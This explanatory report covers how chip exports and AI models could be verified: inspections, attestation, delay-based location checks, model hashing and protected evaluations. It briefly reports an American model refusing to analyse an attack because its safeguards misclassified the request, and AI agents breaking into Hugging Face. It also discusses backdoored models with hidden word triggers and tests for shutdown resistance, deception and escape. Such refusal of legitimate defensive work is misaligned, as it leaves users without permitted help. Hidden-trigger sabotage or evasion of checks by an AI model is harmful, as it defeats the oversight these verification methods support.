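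That is plausible if most chips are in large data centres. If a million chips were instead spread evenly over 1,000 sites, 70 visits a month would give p = 0.07. Smuggled chips often pass through small buyers, so the programme's performance depends partly on how many small buyers there are.

| Assumption | Chance of detection within six months |
|---|---|
| p = 0.39, every visit reveals the diversion | 95% |
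| p = 0.39, half of visits reveal it | 73% |
| p = 0.39, one visit in five reveals it | 39% |
| p = 0.07 (1,000 equal sites), every visit reveals it | 35% |

At d = 0.5, the auditors would need about 14 months, instead of six, to reach a 95% chance of detection. Even this estimate assumes that a smuggler who fools one auditor might fail to fool the next. If half of all smugglers could fool every auditor every time and the other half could fool none, the chance of detection within six months would be about 48%, and no number of extra visits would raise it above 50%.

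The cost of inspections matters much less. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so $2.5 million allows about $3,000 for each one. That looks low for a trip to a foreign data centre and a written report, although Grunewald treats the total as an upper bound. But even if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would be $25 million a year, or about 0.1% of the $27 billion that a million chips are worth at the H200's price. Importers could afford that. The proposal is weaker in what it assumes a visit reveals.

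### Replica servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro, alleging a scheme to send billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China through Southeast Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the case, the men deceived inspectors with non-working replicas, complete with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a local law firm's assistant during an inspection. The accused include a company executive and another senior employee, so the inspectors may have faced people who knew exactly what a genuine server should look like.

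An inspector who counted the machines and read the stickers would have found nothing wrong, so d would have been close to zero, and more visits of the same kind would not have helped.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that the company should tell the inspectors before the visit who will meet them, and that the inspectors should check those people's credentials on arrival. The inspectors should also examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. Remote attestation by a running chip would confirm the chip's identity and is a stronger method, but it takes longer, so the inspectors might screen the machines by serial number and fully test only a few.

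The number of chips auditors test matters a great deal, because a small sample can miss a small diversion. Suppose an operator has sold 1% of the chips in a large data centre and replaced them with replicas, so the count is still correct. An auditor who tests 50 random chips has only a 39% chance of picking a fake, since 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39. If the operator has sold 20% of the chips, the same test is almost certain to find one. Auditors can therefore catch a buyer that was a front from the start far more easily than an otherwise honest data centre that sells a small share of its chips.

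Auditors also visit only the places on their list. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on known facilities in Iraq missed its secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Similarly, an export auditor can find that chips are missing from Johor but will not find the building in China where they now run.

### Bringing the chip to the inspector

Avellar and Grunewald also consider cheaper ways to check. An inspector could ask the operator's staff over live video to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This avoids travel, but staff could stage the scene, and AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Timing a chip's response to a signal from a known place could also show roughly where the chip is.

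Another idea is for the bureau to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate for examination. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so an occasional extra removal would add little work. In one study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. The bureau could lend the owner a spare while a chip was away.

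A replica is much easier to detect on a laboratory bench than in a rack, provided that the embassy has the equipment and trained staff. But the deadline may be too long. Flights from southern China to Singapore take about four hours, so an organised smuggler could remove the requested chip from a server in Shenzhen and have it in Singapore the next day. A shorter deadline would make this harder, but more honest operators would miss it. The method would still burden smugglers, who would have to keep track of every chip and be ready to return any of them.

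Avellar and Grunewald rate both site visits and return requests as highly effective, meaning that even well-resourced opponents would find them hard to evade. They say they based the ratings on judgement rather than testing. The Super Micro indictment suggests that the rating for site visits is too high unless inspectors examine working chips.

### Using the results outside Washington

All these checks serve American rules, and their results go to the American government, but other governments could still use some of them. Singapore's police have investigated a cloud company over suspected re-export of Nvidia chips to China, and an audit of the company's data centres would have given them useful information. As with audits of AI developers, Singapore and the United States could share the facts and judge them differently.

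Under the current proposals, the auditor would send its photographs and report to a database run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Singapore might never see them. Singapore could require a copy as a condition of its own data centre permits, which would add little cost once the visit had taken place. It would also need to know how many chips the auditor had tested, because the auditor could report that all the servers were present whether it had tested working chips or only counted stickers.

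Host governments also have some power over the auditors, since inspectors need permission to work in their territory. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can trace chips owned by foreign companies without cooperation agreements between governments. Singapore might offer access in return for the reports. China has less reason to admit private inspectors working under an American rule. If China kept them out, the bureau could record the chips as unverified and refuse the next licence, but it would have no way of finding the chips it had already allowed to be exported.

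## The case for evidence that machines can check

Some researchers and lawmakers want governments to rely less on a certifier's signature and more on evidence that officials can check on their own computers. This is because a chip can send a report on itself from a building that inspectors may not enter, as long as the chip's owner lets it reply. Officials who read an inspection report on a data centre in Johor have to trust the inspector, but officials in Washington, Kuala Lumpur or Beijing can all run the same check on a signed message from a chip there and get the same result.

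The official still has to trust someone, mainly the company that made the chip, but can repeat the check at any time without sending anyone. For chips, nearly all of this work supports the US export rule, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security is the authority that relies on the evidence. For models, the same tools could support any government's rule, because they tie a certificate to the model that the certifier examined.

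### How a chip identifies itself

Remote attestation takes five steps.

1. In the factory, the maker puts a secret key into the chip, different for each one, and issues a digital certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them.
2. When the chip starts up, it calculates a digest of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A change to one character of the firmware produces a completely different digest.
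3. The official's computer sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the digest and the random number. Because the number is new, an old recording of a genuine reply will not match.
5. The official's computer checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and that certificate against the maker's root certificate, which vouches for all the others. It then compares the digest with the maker's list of approved firmware.

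The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed at the fourth step, because a dummy has no key to sign with. A valid report shows only that a genuine chip with approved firmware responded, so the official still doesn't know where the chip is or who is using it.

NVIDIA (2026) has built these checks into Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service generally available since May. The customer installs a small program, whose code Nvidia has published, that sends readings from the chips to Nvidia's cloud. The service compares firmware with Nvidia's root certificates and approved versions, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic check covers only the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.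 That would exclude the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation that American laboratories must test before it goes to China.

### Measuring distance by delay

A signed reply can also limit how far away the chip is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the random number and times the answer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early account of the method from the institute that also published Grunewald's proposal for export auditors, starts from the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the chip can be at most

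D = 200 × T

kilometres away. A round trip of 10 ms means 5 ms each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose the bureau wants to know whether chips sold to a data centre in Johor have gone to China. It runs a landmark server in Singapore, just across the strait. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in Hainan? |
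|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Yes |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | Yes, or anywhere else on Earth |

An operator can delay the reply, for instance by sending it over a longer route, but that only widens the circle of possible locations. The operator cannot shrink the circle, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, while a slow one rules out very little. Neither gives an exact position, so the chip that answered in 10 ms could be in Johor or in Jakarta.

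Signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than through glass. An official worried about radio or satellite links could use that figure, and the 10 ms chip would still be within 1,500 km, well short of Hainan.

Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Some programs also estimate the most likely location from normal internet speeds. These estimates are more precise but easier to distort, because an operator with an unusually fast private line can shift them. An official who only needs to rule out China doesn't need them.

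### False alarms and blind spots

Messages cross the internet much more slowly than light travels through a straight fibre. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. In its data, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. After a moderate amount of experimenting, IAPS expected that chips near a landmark would often answer too slowly to pass, perhaps in more than half of cases.

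That false-alarm rate matters because most chips are where they should be. Suppose smugglers have diverted 100 of 10,000 chips. If all 100 fail the test and so do half of the other 9,900, then 5,050 chips fail, and only about 2% of those are in the wrong place. If better-placed landmarks cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, about 17% of the chips that fail would be in the wrong place. Correctly located chips in one building use the same connection, so a single visit could clear thousands of them. A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof of smuggling.

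The number of landmarks needed also depends on geography. Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao as a chip's location only if the chip's reply takes less than 6 ms. IAPS thought a few landmarks each would be enough for Africa, Australia and the Americas, but that East Asia would need one for roughly every large city.

The check works only once a chip is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a chip disappears from a lorry or a warehouse, the check can't detect the loss until the chip fails to report. A data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security would need inspectors instead.

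### What it costs

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study he and two colleagues conducted at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Satellite positioning failed on security. IAPS reports that researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment.

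The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared how many diverted chips each method would find for the same money. Inspections never found more than delay checks. Feldgoise still described the method's limitations as serious and wanted inspections to follow up leads from delay checks.

The cost estimates behind this comparison have changed considerably. IAPS expected that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. For a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. But Grunewald estimated that inspecting a million chips would cost about $2.5 million a year, so on his figures inspections could cost less than landmarks. CSET's result is more plausible if a visit to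 a foreign data centre costs well above the $3,000 that his estimate implies.

Researchers also disagree about how soon the method could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and describes the precision as relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be in place within about a year, and mention that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100.

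### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, but it does not insist on delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition, which includes software, firmware, hardware and "periodic on-site audits", and notes that the department would choose among them. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them.

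The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

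On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his approval was the last that negotiators needed. The final text had not yet appeared, and Congress had not yet voted on it.

Nvidia acted first, saying on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia will also keep making physical checks. TecnoAndroid reports that the company gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations. Nvidia may have no contract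 to enforce against a front company that buys servers through a reseller.

Neither the bill nor Nvidia's requirement is designed to inform the country where the chips are. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would receive the location data and alert the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. If Malaysia wanted its own evidence, it could run a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur and require chips to respond to it as a condition of a data-centre permit. Malaysia would still depend on Nvidia for the key, but it would make the measurement itself.

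### Tying a certificate to one model

The kind of digest that identifies a chip's firmware, called a hash, can also identify an AI model. The most common kind of hash is 256 bits long however large the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose a certifier in London tests a model against a Brazilian rule for software in tax offices, then signs a certificate that includes the hash of the model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, officials in Brasília can download them, calculate the hash and compare it with the one on the certificate. They need to trust the certifier's testing but not the website that supplied the file.

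Most frontier models never leave the developer's servers, so Brasília has no model file to check. The developer would have to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's administrator. The processor calculates a hash of the program it loads there, and the program calculates the hash of the weights before using them. The processor signs both hashes in an attestation report. Brasília could set its computer to send taxpayers' files only after receiving a valid report with the certified hash.

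The hash must also cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, since changing those can change its answers as much as changing the weights. A hash is also much stricter than the EU's AI Act, under which a certifier decides which updates matter enough to need a new assessment. The hash changes if the developer corrects one number in the weights, or stores them with fewer digits to save money. A developer that updates its model every week would therefore need either a new certificate each week or a certifier willing to approve new hashes quickly.

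### Secret tests of secret models

A certifier may have a test that it cannot show the developer, such as a set of questions about making malware, while the developer refuses to hand over its model's weights. Protected hardware offers a way to run the test without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the certifier.

The developer and the certifier first agree on a short program and read its code. The program starts in a trusted execution environment, and each side checks the attestation report to confirm that it is the agreed one. The developer sends its weights and the certifier sends its questions only after this check, both encrypted so that only that environment can read them. The program runs the model on the questions, marks the answers and releases a score, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test. A government that trusted neither side could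 check the signature.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. The trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had the same aim and also used small models. Neither trial shows that the method works for a frontier model spread over many chips.

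Releasing only a score protects the test questions well, because a score out of 1,000 gives the developer at most about ten bits of information about them, far too little to reconstruct them. A thousand runs could reveal up to a thousand times as much, so the agreed program has to limit how often anyone can run it.

But a single score is also hard to dispute. If the model fails, the developer cannot see whether the questions were unfair, and the Brazilian government cannot see whether the failures were serious. A neutral expert could have the right to open the record later, though this would make the test less secret. The method also suits fixed questions better than the work of skilled testers, who read each answer before deciding what to try next.

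### Checking an online service from its answers

If a service has no trusted hardware, officials can still compare its answers with those of the certified model. A model's answers to the same question usually vary, so officials have to compare many answers and test whether both sets could have come from the same source.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of this kind. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or retraining, 77.4% of the time. The paper also reports results for 31 commercial services that claimed to offer four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. If the test wrongly flagged one honest service in 20, chance would account for one or two of the 11, so most of them had probably changed something. A difference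 need not make a model more dangerous, since companies also compress models to save money.

A provider can make itself harder to catch by switching models only some of the time. Suppose the certified model says "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time and a cheaper one says it 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of noticing the cheaper model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, officials need about 140 answers. If the provider uses the cheaper model for half of its customers, the gap shrinks to five percentage points and officials need about 530 answers, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

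Anyone can generate the reference answers for a model with published weights. If the model is secret, the certifier would have to collect them during its examination and keep them confidential, so that the provider could not recognise the prompts and treat them differently. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested such methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They found that methods relying on text alone were weak against subtle or adaptive substitution, and saw trusted hardware as a stronger option.

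### Traces of the chips in a finished model

A trained model may also contain evidence relevant to the export rules. Before training, a developer fills a model with pseudorandom starting values, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. The American researcher Will Depue found that some of this pattern can survive training. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that he compared published weights with about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware.

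One researcher identified traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. For one DeepSeek model, he reproduced 445 complete rows of starting values exactly on a real Blackwell chip, but an older H100 did not produce the same result. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

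Any government can repeat this check on published weights without Nvidia's key or the developer's cooperation. But the check can't distinguish a Blackwell chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia from one that a smuggler takes to Shenzhen, because both leave the same trace. The trace also concerns the starting values, not necessarily all the training that followed. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* describes a related method that uses a service's answers to infer its type of chip and its software, but not which model it is running.

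### Who holds the root key

All the attestation checks depend on the maker's root key. If Nvidia issued a certificate for a chip that did not exist, whether by choice or on its government's orders, it would still pass verification on any computer. An official in Beijing who does not trust an American laboratory therefore has little reason to trust a certificate signed with Nvidia's key.

The governments of Nvidia's customers could require it to list every chip certificate in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, as issuers of website certificates already do. A false certificate would then leave a permanent record, but the log would not expose a hidden function in the chip. Publishing the code of Nvidia's monitoring program does not let outsiders inspect the hardware either.

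A government could also identify chips without the maker's key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a way to fingerprint chips of the same model using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between them. A program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. Changing the starting number changes the race, so an operator cannot simply replay an old answer.

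Researchers tested 24 H200 chips, ten times each with two starting numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. Malaysia could record the fingerprints of chips in its own register as they entered the country and check the chips against it later.

Fingerprints are a long way from replacing the key. A register of 100,000 chips would contain many more near-matches than one of 24, and Tee and Happel have not tested whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport or changes in temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time would create an uncertainty of 29 ms, or 2,900 km. The fingerprint could show which chip answered, but officials would need much steadier timing to estimate distance from the same reply.

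### Protections that fail against the owner

Engineers designed trusted hardware mainly to protect customers' data from cloud operators, who would often attack through software. In export control, the suspect may own the building and have months alone with the chip. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia's protected mode is not meant to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access, who might extract the keys. Someone with the keys could set up a decoy to respond to checks in place of a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

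In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to recover attestation keys from Intel's protected environment, which let them make unprotected machines look protected. Better protection will take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that delay checks in software are possible in the near term, but that versions built into strongly tamper-resistant hardware still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak and that governments might need new chips.

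IAPS replies that how well a check works depends on the opponent. Even a weak check will deter a company that depends on its reputation, and a smuggler who wants to stay hidden must spend money on evasion and avoid every slip. An intelligence service that does not mind being caught can probably defeat the system, though at some cost. IAPS compares the check to a spam filter, which people keep although some spam gets through.

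That is a fair defence for export enforcement, where finding some smugglers is useful. It is weaker for a treaty between rival states, because each would have to assume that the other's engineers had opened the chips. Combining methods helps in both cases. A smuggler can use dummy servers to fool an inspector who counts boxes, or a stolen key to fool a landmark server, but would have to defeat both checks if they were used together.

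### Identity without safety

A matching hash shows the Brazilian government that its tax office is using the model that British evaluators tested, but not whether the tests were any good. The protected evaluation has the same limit, because a bad test can run exactly as agreed on trusted hardware.

Supporters can accept this and still argue that verifying a model's identity is worthwhile. Without it, a developer could quietly change a model after an excellent test, and foreign officials would not know that the result was no longer useful. The cryptography is also much further along than the science of testing, so governments could adopt it now and improve the tests later. The risk is that officials will take a verified certificate to mean more than the certifier claimed.

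### A tracker in the buyer's building

Buyers may see a location check as a threat. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies building. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such built-in controls would preserve the world's trust in American technology. Buyers who lose that trust may turn to other suppliers.

Nvidia responds that its software only monitors chips and cannot switch them off, Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would leave location data with companies and give government agencies no live feed. This may reassure an American customer worried about surveillance, but for a Malaysian bank it means that an American company holds the data, within reach of American courts.

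The landmark server needs only a signed reply from the chip, and locating a chip to within 1,000 km reveals almost nothing about a customer's business. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use, temperature and how busy each chip is, because Nvidia built it to help operators run their data centres. Somebody who could read those figures over several months might learn when a company was training a large model. Malaysia could ask for the narrower check, run the landmark itself and tell Washington only whether each chip had passed. The United States would then have to decide whether to rely on a Malaysian measurement.

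## The case for each country doing its own tests

Malaysia could time a chip's reply with its own server because that test needs little more than a computer and a signed message. Other security questions are much harder, such as whether a chip contains a hidden off switch, or whether a model will sabotage the software it writes. Some people hold that no foreign certificate should ever settle these harder questions, however competent the certifier. They think the importing country should write the rule, run the test and be the only government that relies on the result.

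### Why the certifier's country might matter

A certifier has to obey the government of the country where it works, and that government may benefit from a flaw the certifier finds. For decades, more than 120 governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. Buyers found its Swiss location reassuring, but they could not tell from it who controlled the company.

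Ordinary tests are also designed to find accidental flaws. The 3/n rule assumes that failures turn up at random among the cases tested, but someone who plants a flaw chooses when it appears. Suppose a model writes faulty code only when a request contains a particular sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁴ such sequences, so a tester who tried a billion at random would have a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of finding the right one.

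Finally, the importer bears nearly all the harm from a mistaken certificate, while the foreign certifier would lose a client and some of its reputation. Suppose a foreign AI system would save Indonesia's electricity grid $10 million a year, but a hidden flaw could cost the country $50 billion if somebody exploited it in a crisis. Buying the system is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 1 in 5,000 a year. By the 3/n rule, Indonesia would need about 15,000 trouble-free years of experience, combined across all such systems, to be confident that it is.

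Planted flaws are a problem for home testing too, because an Indonesian laboratory is no more likely to guess the six words. Testing at home removes the risk of a disloyal certifier and lets the government keep its questions secret, but it does not reveal a well-hidden flaw. A government that accepts the whole argument may therefore restrict the product whatever its laboratory finds.

### The H20 dispute

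Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to meet US export rules. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export it anyway, then promised in July to allow sales again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks", according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

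The regulator cited no Chinese test in its statement. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking built into exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Representative Bill Foster, one of those lawmakers, had said that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, could already verify their location, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* on the Vietnamese site dientuungdung.vn. The regulator in Beijing thus used a proposal to enforce an American rule as evidence against the chip, though a chip that can report its location cannot necessarily be switched off from abroad.

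The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It did not name a test that the H20 could pass or a laboratory whose findings it would accept. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account reportedly close to the state broadcaster CCTV, then claimed that hardware backdoors made remote shutdown possible. *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, on dientuungdung.vn, reports that Nvidia denied its chips had any backdoor. The company does not appear to have offered an outside inspection, and neither side appears to have published the documents.

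Probably no outside body could have satisfied the regulator. An American laboratory would have answered to the government that Beijing suspected. A Chinese laboratory would have needed Nvidia's design files to do more than observe the chip's external behavior, and Nvidia had commercial reasons to withhold them even if Washington had allowed their export. China also does not belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, through which some governments accept each other's certificates for security products. Even a laboratory that both sides trusted could not have proved that the chip had no backdoor, only reported that it had found none.

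Chinese users could also reduce the risk by cutting the chips off from outside networks. A disconnected chip cannot report its location or carry out a remote command, although a flaw set to act on a certain date would still work. Isolation would suit a military laboratory better than a cloud company, whose customers need to reach the chips.

The dispute carried over to the more powerful H200. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials stopped H200s that Washington had cleared for export, and suppliers of parts for the chip suspended production, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Officials also told Chinese technology companies not to buy the chip unless strictly necessary. They gave no reason, so the motive might have been security fears, a wish to help Chinese chipmakers or a bargaining tactic. The import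 licences that followed in August suggest that Beijing did not think the security risk ruled out all imports.

Some buyers linked to China's military also seem less worried than the regulator. Since 2022, at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids to supply organisations that the United States blacklists for military ties, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or chips with matching specifications. This is weak evidence of what those buyers thought after the summons, because some awards may predate it and winning a bid does not prove delivery.

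### Chinese models in the American market

A year after the summons, US officials raised their own concerns about a foreign AI model. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained Kimi K3 on the output of a larger model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it.

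The complaint concerned intellectual property, but officials discussed remedies from national security policy. These included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with makers of Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In 2025 officials had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI*. Each cloud company would then have had to certify a product it was selling.

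American businesses resisted a ban on Chinese AI models. In a letter, 179 startups called it "a tax on intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would also have been hard to enforce once anyone could download the models. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

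Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed that the United States admit any highly capable model, American or Chinese, only after it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Testing would continue after release, and the government could withdraw a model if it found a new flaw. An industry body or auditors vetted by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, might do the testing. Companies with complaints about distillation could take them to the US International Trade Commission, which can already exclude goods that infringe intellectual property.

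The article adds that China would have little ground to object, since the CAC screens every model offered to the public there, foreign or domestic, for compliance with China's content rules. It also argues that a ban would deprive American defenders of a useful tool. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an American closed model refused to analyse the attack because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

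The proposal works better for online services than for models that anyone can download. Officials could order a cloud company to stop offering Kimi K3, but they could not recall the copies people have downloaded since Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that there was no general US ban on these models by mid-October, but Congress was considering narrower ones. The China FIREWALL Act would keep models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them, out of federal agencies. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, along with models substantially derived from them. As Zhou describes them, both measures would exclude models because of who made them, and passing a test would not exempt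 a model.

### What the official tests found

A lack of test results did not prompt those bills. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

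GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software that exploits security holes, but it resisted prompts designed to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. The full report warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American office, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In 41 tasks that required exploiting a flaw, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while leading American models did so in 20.

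That looks reassuring beside the model's high scores on industry benchmarks, and it shows why a government might want its own test. But *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment came out. The British institute warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

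Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a compatible result with different tasks. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved none of the hardest tasks but made meaningful progress, and it worked more reliably over long sessions than the open models the firm had tested before.

If safeguards on an open model give so little protection, a test for admission has to focus on what the model can do without them. A strict limit on cyber skills would then exclude every open model above it, including American ones. The findings also concern a different question from the one the CAC asked Nvidia. They show what a criminal could do with the model, but give little evidence of whether it would act against an honest user.

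Another government would also have to consider who did the testing. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, drafted rules against Chinese open models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A Brazilian ministry might suspect CAISI of favouring American products, though Britain's part in the Kimi K3 test and Irregular's separate result make that less likely.

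### Countries without laboratories

Brazil's government could repeat the tests on Moonshot's published weights without the company's permission, if it had the staff and computers. It would need an American developer's permission to examine a closed model as thoroughly. Most governments would struggle to do either.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or regulators, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan, Britain and the European Union. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety rely on self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those, in the EU and South Korea,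 require the company that built a model to have it evaluated.

In this count, self-assessment includes a hospital or ministry testing a system it has bought, which is a modest form of importer-run testing. New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception. Japan's guideline for government buyers calls for checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. A country without a national laboratory could copy either approach, though a purchasing officer is unlikely to find a planted flaw.

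Governments are building the capacity to test faster than they are making tests mandatory. Thirty of the provisions assign evaluation to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, sandboxes or standards programmes without requiring anyone to be evaluated. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute tests the frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot make companies change them.

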